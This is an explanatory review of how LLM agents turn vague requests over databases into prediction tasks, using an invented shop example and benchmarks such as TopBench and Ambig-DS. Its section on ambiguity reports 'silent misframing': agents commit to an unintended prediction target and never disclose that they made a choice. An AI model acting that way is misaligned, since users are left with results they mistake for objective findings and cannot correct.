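# Why LLM agents struggle to infer a prediction task from a vague request over data

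## What a prediction task has to specify

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that can write prose and computer code. An LLM agent is such a model with tools that let it open files, run the code it has written and act on the output. Companies now give these agents work that used to go to data scientists. Much of it is prediction, which means estimating from past records something nobody has observed yet. People usually ask for a prediction in a sentence or two, but training a predictive model requires specifying exactly what to predict, for whom, as of when, and how to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the agent has to fill in whatever the person leaves out.

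For example, a small online shop might have a database with tables of customers, products and orders, where each order has a customer, a date and an amount. At the start of October 2026, the owner gives an agent access to the database and asks, "Which customers should we worry about before the holidays?"

The agent first lists the tables and columns, prints a few rows, and checks how many customers there are and how far back the orders go. Then it writes a short program, runs it, reads the output (a table, a score, an error message), and improves the program until it has a result to deliver. *RelAgent* (Huang, Tichelman and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this loop to relational databases, whose tables refer to one another, as an order refers to a customer. Its agent queries the database, proposes a set of input quantities and a type of model, and receives a score on examples the model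 did not train on. It can look up which of those examples the model got wrong before trying again.

The agent does much better when it can test its program and try again. Huang and colleagues measured their system by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Over twelve yes-or-no tasks, the agent averaged 78.38% with test runs and 66.86% when it had to write its final program without any.

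But in those experiments the agent never had to work out what to predict, because each task came as rows that already contained an entity, a date and, for the training examples, the right answer. The shop owner has supplied none of these, and the database has no column that records worry.

### The parts of the task

The *entity* is the kind of thing that each prediction is about. In the shop it is presumably a customer, but the task must also specify which customers to include, since the table contains even someone who bought one mug in 2019. *4DBInfer* (2024), a collection of prediction problems over databases, includes a task on whether users will stop buying. The task covers only active users, defined as those with at least ten reviews in the two years before the prediction. Changing that cut-off would change the population and, quite possibly, the model.

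The *target* is the quantity or label that the model learns to predict. Everyday words such as "drop out", or the even vaguer "worry", rarely specify it precisely. *Machine learning 2.0 Engineering data driven AI products* (Kanter, Schreck and Veeramachaneni, 2018) describes a developer who wants to know which students will drop out of an online course. Dropping out could mean that a student never returns to the website, stops watching the videos, or stops handing in assignments, and these don't always happen together.

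A prediction task also has to specify its timing. The *anchor time* is the moment at which someone makes the prediction, and the *prediction window* is the period after it that the target covers. Changing the window changes what counts as customer loss, which businesses call churn. *RelBench* (2024), another benchmark of database problems, defines churn at a retailer as no transactions in the next week, whereas the 4DBInfer task covers the next three months. A task can also leave a gap, usually called the lead, between the anchor time and the start of the window. The shop owner may well need one, because a warning on Monday about a customer who will be gone by Tuesday leaves no time to post a voucher.

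*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) lists six questions that a doctor might have in mind when asking whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor might mean within the next 12 hours, in exactly 12 hours, between 8 and 12 hours from now, at any time during the admission, during a planned operation, or within 30 days of discharge. The model could also make predictions once a day or every hour, and more frequent predictions may give staff more false alarms to deal with.

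The anchor time also limits the *usable inputs* because of how a model learns. In *supervised learning*, a program receives many past cases with the right answers, called labels, and fits a rule that predicts the labels from the inputs. The shop has no labels yet for the autumn of 2026, but it does for 2025. So the agent can move the anchor time back to 1 October 2025, work out from later orders what each customer did next, and pair that label with what the shop knew about the customer before that date. *Predictive Query Language* (Kocijan, Sunil and colleagues, 2026), which presents a formal language for writing such tasks down, describes the result as a training table with three basic columns for entity, anchor time and target. Each pair of entity and anchor time has exactly one label. Moving the anchor time further back adds more rows.

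Only records from before the anchor time may serve as inputs. Including later information, known as *leakage* of future information, trains the model on facts it will not have when it is used and makes its test score too high. 4DBInfer gives the example of predicting how many stars a customer will give a product. The text of the same review would be a strong predictor, but it should not be an input because customers normally write the text and choose the stars together. The customer's earlier reviews can be used.

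Leakage can also enter through the choice of anchor time, where it is harder to spot. Lauritsen and colleagues trained the same five kinds of model on records of 19,976 admissions from a Danish hospital, using four different arrangements of time. The best AUROC was 90.6% under one arrangement and 74.7% to 77.9% under the other three. The highest-scoring arrangement placed the anchor time 12 hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and at a random point for those who did not. Nobody on a ward can know that onset is exactly 12 hours away, so this setup depended on information from the future, and Lauritsen and colleagues concluded that it had little or no clinical value. It also produced an association between high blood oxygen and sepsis, which is the reverse of what is medically expected.

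The task also has to specify what form the answer should take and how to judge it. The *output form* depends partly on the target. Predicting a category, such as whether a customer orders again, is *classification*, while predicting a number, such as how much the customer spends, is *regression*. Even within classification, the owner might want a list of names, a probability for each customer, or a ranking that starts with the customers least likely to order again.

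The *evaluation objective* is the metric used to judge predictions, together with the form of output that metric requires. The choice of metric can change which model looks better. Kanter and colleagues imagine two fraud detectors with the same rate of false alarms, one of which has a 3% higher detection rate. The one with the higher detection rate turns out worse when the developer adds up what the bank must refund for missed frauds, because a missed $10,000 transaction costs as much as a thousand missed $10 ones. In the shop example, an owner who has time to phone twenty people cares about the top twenty names and hardly at all about the order of the rest.

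Medical statisticians have arrived at much the same list of requirements as database engineers, so these requirements are not specific to databases or agents. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for reporting medical prediction studies, includes the target population, the outcome and its time horizon, the reason for choosing that outcome, and how and when researchers measured each predictor.

### Four customers, three readings

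The table shows four invented customers of the shop, with the anchor time at the start of 1 October 2025. A 30-day window runs to the end of 30 October and a 90-day window to the end of 29 December. The last three columns give the labels under three readings of "worry": the customer places no order in the next 30 days, places no order in the next 90 days, or spent something in the previous 90 days and spends at most half as much in the next 90.

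| Customer | Orders in the 90 days before | Orders in the 90 days after | No order in 30 days | No order in 90 days | Spending down by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12 July, $40; 20 September, $40 | 9 November, $45; 12 December, $50 | yes | no | no |
| Karim | 5 July, $90; 8 August, $80; 14 September, $100 | 6 October, $30; 20 November, $35 | no | no | yes |
| Joan | 20 August, $60 | none | yes | yes | yes |
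| Pete | none (last order 2 May, $55) | none | yes | yes | no |

Ruth buys every couple of months and had no reason to buy in October. She counts as a worry under the 30-day reading, although she went on to spend more than before, $95 compared with $80. Karim never stopped ordering, so he is not a worry under either reading about missing orders, even though his spending fell from $270 to $65. Pete spent nothing before or after, so his spending could not fall by half, and he is not a worry under the third reading. He would not be in the table at all if the agent had kept only customers with a recent order. Each of the four customers is a worry under at least one reading, but only Joan is a worry under all three.

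A real training table would have thousands of such rows. A model trained on the 30-day labels will tend to flag people who order seldom, including Ruth, while one trained on the spending labels will probably lean towards people who have just spent a lot over the summer, because their spending has the most room to drop. Both models could be as accurate as the data allow and still give the owner different names in October 2026. The phrase "before the holidays" doesn't settle which label to use either. It might mark the end of the prediction window, or only the date by which the owner wants to act, in which case the window should probably include December. The 30-day window closes before the holiday season has properly begun.

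The choice of target can also change decisions in data more realistic than an invented table. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used a public dataset modelled on one hospital's patients, where the task is to select the highest-risk patients for a programme of extra care. They compared three targets: a patient's total healthcare costs, the avoidable part of those costs, and the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the weight given to each of the three predictions could flip the decision in nearly 5% of cases, whereas switching between almost equally accurate models of any single target could flip only about 1 to 2%.

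So the choice of target affected more people than the choice of model did. Still, when the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of them were the same under every weighting. Those three targets all measure some aspect of poor health, so we would expect them to overlap. The shop's three readings might overlap less, since a missed month and a halved budget are different events, but that would depend on the shop.

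### Where an answer can fail

An agent that gives the shop owner a poor list may have gone wrong at any of three stages, and the list alone often does not show which.

The agent may not have recognized that the question calls for a prediction. It can easily sort customers in the orders table by the date of their last purchase and return those with the oldest dates. That is a *lookup*, an answer that retrieves or aggregates values already in the data. It would put Pete first and miss Karim, who ordered in September. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that imply a prediction without asking for one, treats recognition as a separate step. The model must first extract from the question a case whose outcome is not in the table, then learn from the table how to estimate that outcome.

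An agent may also recognize that it should predict but pick the wrong thing to predict. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) uses the word *framing* for the choices that turn a prompt and a dataset into a well-posed learning problem, including the target, the objective, the output form and the inputs available at prediction time. It uses *silent misframing* for cases where an agent settles on an unintended framing and does not mention that it made a choice. The code runs and the file is in the right format, so nothing prompts the owner to object.

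Before agents, people usually made this choice in conversation. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the tools that then automated parts of machine learning and found that a data scientist and someone who knew the business still had to formulate the task by hand, often in a long process. It ranked the tools by how much of the work they automated, and no existing system reached the top level, the only one that included formulating the task.

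Finally, the agent may frame the task as the owner would have wanted but model it badly, with weak inputs or a poor choice of algorithm. Agents already do well at modeling. On the same twelve tasks, Huang and colleagues' agent averaged 78.38%, compared with 75.62% for the best pipeline that used inputs designed by human data scientists. Only one system in their comparison had a higher average, a proprietary model built for relational data, at 79.60%.

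Most tests of agents do not separate these stages. An *end-to-end score*, a single mark for the final answer, drops whether the agent misread the question or fitted a poor model. Ji and colleagues make this complaint about earlier benchmarks for questions over tables. The score an agent receives after each of its own attempts can also miss a misreading, because it compares the predictions with whatever labels the agent has built. Weak inputs lower that score, and the agent can respond. But if the owner was thinking of customers like Karim and the agent has built 30-day labels, every round of revision raises the score by making the agent better at finding Ruth.

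## What a request leaves unsaid

A shop owner who asks which customers to worry about has some idea of what that means, even without saying it. *Implicit intent* is whatever a user wants but has not stated, whether or not anyone could work it out. It also occurs outside prediction. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on unstated requirements, gives the example of someone at a medical appointment who asks for Do Not Disturb on their phone. Silencing everything would follow the instruction, but the person may still expect a call from an emergency contact to get through.

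### Four kinds of gap

Suppose the owner asks in October, "How many orders will we get in December?" The question doesn't specify the year or whether to count the whole month, but by convention it means all of the coming December. An agent that stopped to check would annoy the owner.

Sometimes the agent can use the data to fill a gap that convention doesn't. Suppose the shop sells a yearly tea subscription and the owner asks, "Which subscribers will renew?" The request doesn't give a prediction window, but the agent can find one by checking the subscriptions table, because every row has an end date and people renew around then or not at all. The end date only determines when the outcome happens, so the agent still doesn't know how many weeks' warning the owner would like.

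People also leave things out because they are happy for someone else to decide. Someone who asks an agent to "estimate what each customer will spend next year" probably doesn't care whether it uses decision trees or linear regression, as long as the estimates are good. A choice was probably left to the agent if the person wouldn't object on learning afterwards which option it took.

An agent can settle other gaps only by asking. For example, a user might ask "Which deliveries will be late?" about a database that records when each parcel left and arrived, but not the arrival date the owner promised over the phone. A parcel that takes five days is late if the owner promised three and early if the owner promised seven. If the database had a column of promised dates, the agent could answer the same question from the data. Whether an agent needs to ask therefore depends on the data as well as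 the wording of the request.

The owner's question, "Which customers should we worry about before the holidays?", has each kind of gap. By convention, "the holidays" means the next ones. The order history shows how long customers usually go between purchases, which rules out some unreasonable time windows. The agent can choose the algorithm. But only the owner can decide whether to worry about Karim, who still orders but spends far less than he used to. This last gap makes the request *underspecified*, meaning that it fits more than one prediction task even when read with the data.

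### Cooperative and uncooperative queries

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) offers an account of why people leave gaps in their requests and which ones a system should fill. It starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 argument that people cooperate in conversation by following certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Applied to data requests, this suggests that users will leave out whatever they expect the system to supply.

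To answer a query, a system needs what Gomm and colleagues call an actionable interpretation, meaning one exact procedure and the exact data to run it on. They call the process of reaching this interpretation *grounding*. The user does some of it, either explicitly, by naming Apple Inc., for example, or through context, as with "past 20 years", which is clear to anyone who knows the current year. The system infers the rest. In *conventional grounding*, it applies a near-universal convention, such as taking "highest mountain" to mean the highest in the world. In *selective grounding*, it chooses among reasonable options the user left open. For instance, it could answer a question about the relationship between two quantities with a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares their rank orders.

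A query is *cooperative* if its wording, plus reasonable inference, leads to at least one valid interpretation. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is cooperative, although the system must still decide which years to include and when summer starts. Gomm and colleagues call a query *uncooperative* if it has no such interpretation. An example is "What is the average temperature?", which gives no location when no convention provides one. They suggest that the user may have a mistaken picture of what the system can do or already knows. An *unambiguous* query is a cooperative one that leaves the system no choices beyond applying conventions.

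The scheme has no separate category for gaps that the data can fill, such as the renewal date. Gomm and colleagues designed it for an open setting, where users ask before anyone has found the relevant tables. They note that a known database supplies a good deal of context, so its users can leave more unsaid. For an agent that already has the shop's database, inspecting the data is a large part of interpreting the request, so it makes sense to treat these gaps separately.

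Grice's maxim fits people who know what they want and are keeping the request short. The information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued in 1980 that people often cannot specify what they need, because the need arises from what they don't know. The shop owner is in this position. Naming halved spending as the target would require knowing that good customers tend to halve their spending before they stop buying, which is already much of the answer.

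*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) builds this difficulty into a later version of the framework. Some users can supply what they left out when asked, like a person who wants "the average income" and only has to name a place. Others don't know what the data contain or what methods are available, and can't give a useful answer until the system has shown them something. The shop owner may have no opinion about 30 days versus 90 until they learn that a typical customer orders, say, every seven weeks.

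### An audit of 15 datasets

To find out how complete queries usually are, Gomm and colleagues examined 15 datasets for testing systems on tables. Some contain factual questions, others contain questions to translate into SQL (the standard language for querying databases), and others contain longer analysis tasks. They sampled up to 500 queries from each dataset and had GPT-5 judge them on five points. A query counted as unambiguous only if it identified its entities, its time period and its domain, such as a country or company, and made both its goal and its method clear. GPT-5 allowed for convention, so a query with no date could pass if the latest figures were the obvious reading.

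Few of the queries were unambiguous, especially in the datasets that call for complex analysis. Gomm and colleagues (2026) applied the same classifiers to 18 benchmarks and found that more than half of the queries were insufficiently specified in 16 of them. The exceptions were NQ-Tables (31.6%) and FeTaQA (47.4%), which both consist of short questions over Wikipedia tables. Longer queries were not more complete. TopBench, the benchmark of implied predictions, averages 108.8 words per query and is still among the 16.

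To check the original audit, a data-science expert reviewed GPT-5's labels for 148 queries and upheld the overall verdict for 95.3% of them. This was a fairly weak test because the expert saw the model's label first. Gomm and colleagues chose this method because annotators in early trials had often disagreed due to differences in background knowledge rather than judgement.

A more serious limitation, for an agent that already has the data, is that the judge rated each query as if it came without a table. It marked a query as ambiguous if the only indication of period was a phrase like "in the dataset". Many of the failing queries specified what to do and were unclear only about which data to use. An agent with the right file open would therefore be stuck less often than these figures suggest. However, none of the five points covers the anchor time or the evaluation objective, so a prediction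 request could pass all five and still fit several tasks.

The audit also counted *data-privileged* queries, which rely on knowledge a real user would lack in the open setting. They might contain a column header such as "first_name", a private value such as order "#A729-T", or a reference to the table itself. Such queries were common, particularly in the datasets for complex analysis. In the 2026 follow-up, Gomm and colleagues found none in NQ-Tables, but they labelled 70.0% of queries in the data-analysis benchmark InfiAgent-DABench and 85.0% in TopBench as data-privileged. These labels are less certain, because in the first audit two experts who independently labelled 145 queries agreed only 80% of the time. The model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

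The shop owner might well know some column names, so a privileged query isn't always unrealistic. But the agent has much less to interpret when the query names the right column than when it uses a word like "worry".

### Is leaving things out a defect?

Gomm and colleagues call underspecification "a feature, not a problem". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users cannot specify an analysis completely, because it involves many choices and they have limited knowledge of the data and methods.
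2. People who are cooperating leave out what they expect the other side to supply.
3. So a gap in a request usually tells the system something: either the answer is obvious or the user is content to let the system choose.
4. A competent system can apply the obvious answer or make a reasonable choice.
5. Leaving the gap is therefore a sensible division of labour, and the system should fill it rather than treat the request as faulty.

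Much of this omission is reasonable. In *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on incomplete questions to language models, Huang (2025) reviews linguistic research on why people leave things out. Doing so saves the speaker effort, and listeners can recover the meaning from shared knowledge. The shop owner is also unlikely to fill in a form that lists every choice in an analysis.

The third step is the weak one. Belkin's argument supports the claim that users cannot specify everything, but it undermines the claim that their omissions are deliberate. An owner who doesn't mention an algorithm is probably leaving the choice to the agent, but one who doesn't mention a prediction window may never have thought about it, in which case the omission doesn't give the agent permission to choose. The two omissions look the same in the request. Gomm and colleagues exclude uncooperative queries from the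 argument, but an agent still has to work out whether it has received one.

Filling gaps also depends on shared context, and a language model has little of it. When Huang asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", the model treated "we" as the United States. Any user from elsewhere would notice that mistake, but Huang warns that people may miss similar ones on unfamiliar topics. A human assistant who had heard the shop owner complain about Karim all summer would know what "worry" meant, but the agent has only the sentence and the database.

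The argument's strength also depends on what the system is choosing. If it reports the mean temperature for Copenhagen when the user wanted the median, the number will probably be close, and the user can see the word "mean". Choosing the wrong prediction target can do much more damage, and the mistake is harder to notice because the result is a list of names that looks just like the right one.

The owner can't check the list until the prediction window has closed, and even then the check can mislead. Suppose the agent flags Ruth, the owner posts her a voucher, and she orders in November, as she would have done anyway. The owner now has a reason to trust the list, while Karim keeps drifting away. Agents often seem not to mention that a request is ambiguous. On tasks that Stoisser and colleagues had deliberately made ambiguous, agents committed to the wrong target 39–63% of the time and never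 flagged the ambiguity.

*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) suggests how much guessing lowers the success rate when people ask ambiguous questions about tables. On one of its datasets, the success rate was 26.3% with the ambiguities unresolved and 86.2% with all of them resolved. Resolving them also helped substantially on four other datasets, but made little difference on a sixth, where the SQL was so complex that success depended mostly on the ability to write it.

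This objection is stronger against filling gaps silently than against filling them at all. Gomm and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that a system must disclose any choice it makes among several valid readings, since users might otherwise mistake that choice for an objective finding. A single sentence, such as "I counted customers as lost if they placed no order for 90 days", would give the owner a chance to bring up Karim.

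But an agent can only disclose a choice that it has recognised. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts responses to incomplete queries by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing a gap. Requiring agents to disclose their choices does not help in the last case.

### How often models guess right

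The division of labour works only if models fill gaps well. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as reminding travellers about visas. Each prompt in the main experiment included only ten of the 20, and a script or a language model then checked the outputs against the requirements.

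On average, models were 22.6% less likely to meet a requirement when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, they still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn formatting preferences in training because those preferences are widely shared, whereas special cases are hard to foresee. They did not test prediction targets, but if the pattern carries over, an agent will format a table neatly without being asked and miss how a particular shop defines a lost customer.

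Correct guesses were also unstable. Models' performance on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. After model updates, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. If an update between October and November similarly changed how the shop's agent interpreted "worry", the owner would get a different list and might think the customers had changed.

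The models in that study are now old, and 60 requirements is a small sample, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, found that they complied less well when the limits on their work were unclear, and that they seldom asked about those limits. It advises users to state which data an agent may access and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer this from the goal.

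Stating every requirement can make a model less likely to follow each one. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. That supports leaving some things to the model. But a prediction task has only about half a dozen parts, so an owner who knew them all could reasonably write them down, though Belkin's argument implies that many owners won't know them yet.

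## Recognising that a question calls for a prediction

Before an agent can choose a prediction window for the shop owner, it has to notice that the answer is not in the database yet. Otherwise it may just list the customers who have been away longest. TopBench, the benchmark of implied predictions, tests for this mistake. Each question comes with a table of past cases.

### One insurance question and three replies

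In one TopBench question, a 51-year-old man who has just had his annual check-up asks "what kind of medical insurance bill should I be preparing for this year". He lives in the southwest, has a body mass index (BMI) of 39.7 and one child on his insurance plan, and does not smoke. The table lists other people's age, sex, BMI, number of children, smoking status, region and medical charges, but he is not in it. The correct answer is $9,391.

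Ji and colleagues show three replies to this message. Qwen3-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, treated the message as a request to search the table for someone who matched on every point. It reported finding a 51-year-old non-smoker from the southwest with the same BMI, whose charges were $10,714. That figure would have been a decent guess, but the man had no children, so the model kept searching and never gave an answer.

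DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct received the table as text, compared the man with similar people and estimated $9,630 to $10,000. When it could run code, it fitted a linear regression, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each year of age, each point of BMI and so on, and predicted $13,500 to $14,000. Its reply also included the range of charges for the most similar men in the table, $8,068 to $11,576, which contains the right answer.

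Ji and colleagues see the comparison with similar people as a retrieval habit. They consider the regression the right approach, but with a poor result, because such a simple formula misses the way age and BMI interact. Their view of the comparison is a little harsh, since both DeepSeek replies treat the bill as unknown and try to estimate it, and the comparison came closer despite being cruder. Only Qwen3-Thinking mistook the question for a search and looked for the man himself.

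### Two ways for an answer to be missing

In TopBench's formal account, each past case pairs a profile *x* (age, BMI and so on) with an outcome *y* (the charges). The system uses the user's message to extract a profile *x′* that is not in the table, uses the past cases to learn a function *f* that turns profiles into outcomes, and returns *f(x′)*. In the insurance example, *x′* describes the 51-year-old man and *f(x′)* is an estimate of his charges.

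A lookup needs no such function. If someone asks for the average charges of non-smokers in the southwest, the agent can select those rows and take the mean, which is a fact about the table.

Another benchmark, *RDL-Bench* (Cheng and Luo, 2026), uses time to separate predictions from lookups. The answer to a lookup, such as which cities had the most customers in a given period, is whatever a correct query returns from the current database. Each predictive question, such as whether a seller is likely to get low ratings next month, has an anchor time. Its answer comes from records after that time, so no query on the earlier records can return it.

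The shop fits this second definition better, because Ruth and Karim both have rows in the customers table but their behaviour after 1 October is missing. The mistake may be harder to spot here than in the insurance case, because an agent that searches for worrying customers will find Pete, while a search for the 51-year-old man will fail to find him.

Averaging similar rows falls between lookup and prediction. It is a lookup in form because it only aggregates values already in the data. But it works much like nearest-neighbour regression, a standard prediction method that estimates an unknown case from the known cases most like it. A careful analyst would also decide what counts as similar and test the method on past cases with known outcomes. An agent that averages a few rows that look about right has done neither, so it has no measure of how far off its estimate might be. An agent can still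 recognise that a question calls for a prediction without training a model, which matters for interpreting the results below.

### How TopBench works

The benchmark has 779 questions built on 35 tables from healthcare, finance and everyday decisions. The tables come from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, and they range from a few hundred rows to more than six million. The questions are of four types:

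- **Single-point prediction (274 questions).** Estimate one unknown outcome, such as the insurance bill.
- **Decision making (186).** Predict the outcome for two or more cases and pick the best, or the worst.
- **Treatment effect analysis (105).** Predict the outcome before and after a change, such as moving to another region and losing weight, and report whether it goes up or down. Strictly, this compares two predictions. It measures the effect of the change only if the people who differ in region or weight are otherwise alike.
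- **Ranking and filtering (214).** Score a list of new candidates and return the ones that qualify, for example the three women likely to generate the largest payouts.

Ji and colleagues had a language model write the questions, some from the perspective of an ordinary person with a problem and others from that of someone who holds the data, such as a hiring manager. Other models and human experts then reviewed the questions. Five annotators rated a sample of 48 questions 4 out of 5 for authenticity.

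Ji and colleagues tested nine models. Five are general models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct and Qwen3-Instruct. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Thinking are versions that reason at greater length, and the two TableLLM models specialise in tables. In the text-only setting, the prompt includes the table, or randomly chosen rows if the whole table does not fit. In the agent setting, the model is given the file name and column headings, and can write and run Python code for several rounds. The ranking questions appear only in the agent setting because the answer has to be a file.

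A correct choice between cases, or a correct direction of change, scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Numerical estimates can receive partial credit. For these, 60% of the total comes from a basic score, which is 1 minus the error divided by the outcome's full range in the table. The other 40% depends on how well a predicted range overlaps a band around the true value, with a penalty for very wide ranges.

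This scoring is lenient. The sample rows from the insurance table already include charges from $1,254 to $58,571. DeepSeek's regression was off by about $4,400, less than 8% of that range, so it would keep more than 92% of the points for its central estimate. An average over similar people would usually score well too, so the scores for numerical questions don't sharply separate lookups from predictions.

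### What the models scored

The first column of scores is for the text-only setting, and the others are for agents that could run code. "Ranking" is the share of the correct top candidates that the agent found when it had to order candidates by a predicted number. "Filtering" is the F1 score, which combines the share of correct candidates that the agent found with the share of its selections that were correct.

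| Model | Single-point, text only | Single-point | Decision | Treatment | Ranking | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
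| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| TableLLM-13B | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores are low, but some of the questions would be hard for anyone. For the decision questions, Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases with nearly equal outcomes. In one, three 18-year-olds have charges of $1,720, $1,726 and $1,728, and the user wants to know whose will be lowest. DeepSeek got this right both with and without code, but a model can fully understand such a question and still answer it wrongly because the outcomes differ by only a few dollars.

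The ranking questions give clearer evidence of misreading because many of them combine a stated condition with an implied prediction. Every model met the stated conditions, such as listing only women, at least 98% of the time, but even the best agent found only about half of the right candidates. Some of that shortfall must come from weak modelling, but we would also expect this pattern from an agent that applies the stated filter and guesses at the rest.

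Qwen3-Instruct's score on single estimates fell from 0.57 without code to 0.43 with it. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to the model writing code to retrieve data when it should have been modelling. So the model could produce an estimate from rows in its prompt, but searched the file for an answer once it had a tool to do so. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it requires the agent to use the code tool to read the file and inspect its contents, and does not mention prediction.

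The explanations did little to help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. A second language model graded the logic of each reply. On the decision questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 for logic in the text-only setting but chose correctly only 57% of the time. The estimates behind its choices scored 0.22, partly because models often named a winner without estimating anything.

### How often the agents trained a model

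Ji and colleagues also checked whether the agents' code trained a predictive model. DeepSeek trained one in over 60% of cases, usually with a standard method such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Qwen3-Instruct mostly filtered rows or did simple arithmetic.

On average, agents scored higher in runs where they trained a model, whether the question called for a single estimate, a decision or a treatment effect. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that modelling matters for precision. But the agents chose when to train a model, and they may have done so more often on clean tables or on questions with an obvious purpose, where any method would have scored well. The LLMs also differ in more than how often they train models, so DeepSeek's lead over Qwen3-Instruct doesn't show how much Qwen3-Instruct would gain from training them more often.

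DeepSeek trained models readily, but it scored 0.58 on single estimates with code and 0.59 without, so any gain from modelling seems to have been offset by losses elsewhere. Ji and colleagues found that weaker LLMs often skipped basic preparation, such as converting text categories into numbers, and passed the raw table straight to the algorithm.

A language model can also predict fairly well without training anything, at least on yes-or-no questions. Cheng and Luo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the structure of a database and some summary statistics, and it answered 71% of such questions correctly, averaged over six databases. XGBoost, a popular method for tables, averaged 60% after training on examples, and the best method designed for linked tables reached 77%. When the answer was a number, Claude's average error was more than three times that of the best trained method (2.70 against 0.73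 on a normalised scale), mainly because its guesses were very inaccurate on one database.

The choice of model also depends on the amount of past data. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) concludes that a strong language model is a reasonable starting point when almost no rows have known outcomes, and that trained models do better when many rows do. The shop has years of orders, so its agent should train a model.

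### How much of the loss is misreading?

Ji and colleagues conclude that even strong models often confuse prediction with retrieval. To measure how much this hurts performance, they reran the tests with hints that named the target column, gave the type of task and described what the columns meant. They also built a reference system that received the correct target and profile for each question, so it did not have to interpret anything. It chose the best of six strong prediction methods and scored 0.76 on single estimates.

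Together these roughly divide the loss into two parts. The gain from hints estimates the loss from misreading the question, and the gap between the hinted score and 0.76 estimates the loss from weak modelling. The table shows this split for single estimates by agents with code.

| Model | No hints | With hints | Gain from hints | Still short of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
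| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

By this measure, misreading accounts for about 40% of Qwen3-Instruct's shortfall, 30% of Gemini's, 25% of GPT-5.2's and 11% of DeepSeek's. Modelling is the larger problem for all four. The remaining gap of 0.24 between the reference system and a perfect score is not attributed to either. Some of it is noise, because two people with the same profile can have different medical bills.

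Qwen3-Instruct is the clearest case of a model misinterpreting the question. It used machine-learning libraries far more often with hints, so it was evidently able to train a model but had not identified the need for one. Even so, its score with hints, 0.56, only returned to its level without code or hints, so the hints mostly offset the harm from having a search tool.

Hints had mixed effects on the other types of question. On treatment effects, they raised DeepSeek from 0.57 to 0.68, almost level with the reference system's 0.69, so misreading the question could explain nearly all of that gap. But they lowered Qwen3-Instruct from 0.53 to 0.50. With only 105 such questions, a few answers either way can move a score by several points. On decisions, hints didn't help DeepSeek and lowered Gemini's score by 0.04, while the reference system scored 0.72 against Gemini's original 0.65. This fits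 how Ji and colleagues picked the cases, since knowing what to predict won't help an agent distinguish between two people whose charges differ by $5.

On the filtering questions, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.38 to 0.48 and DeepSeek from 0.48 to 0.55. A request for "high-priority" candidates may not make clear to an agent which column represents priority, and the hints also specified that column.

The main weakness of the estimate is that the hints combined three kinds of information, and only one of them, the type of task, directly concerns whether to predict. Naming the target column helps a model that already knew it should predict but would have chosen the wrong quantity. Column descriptions can help it pick better inputs, which is part of modelling. The gain from hints is therefore probably larger than the loss from mistaking a prediction for a lookup.

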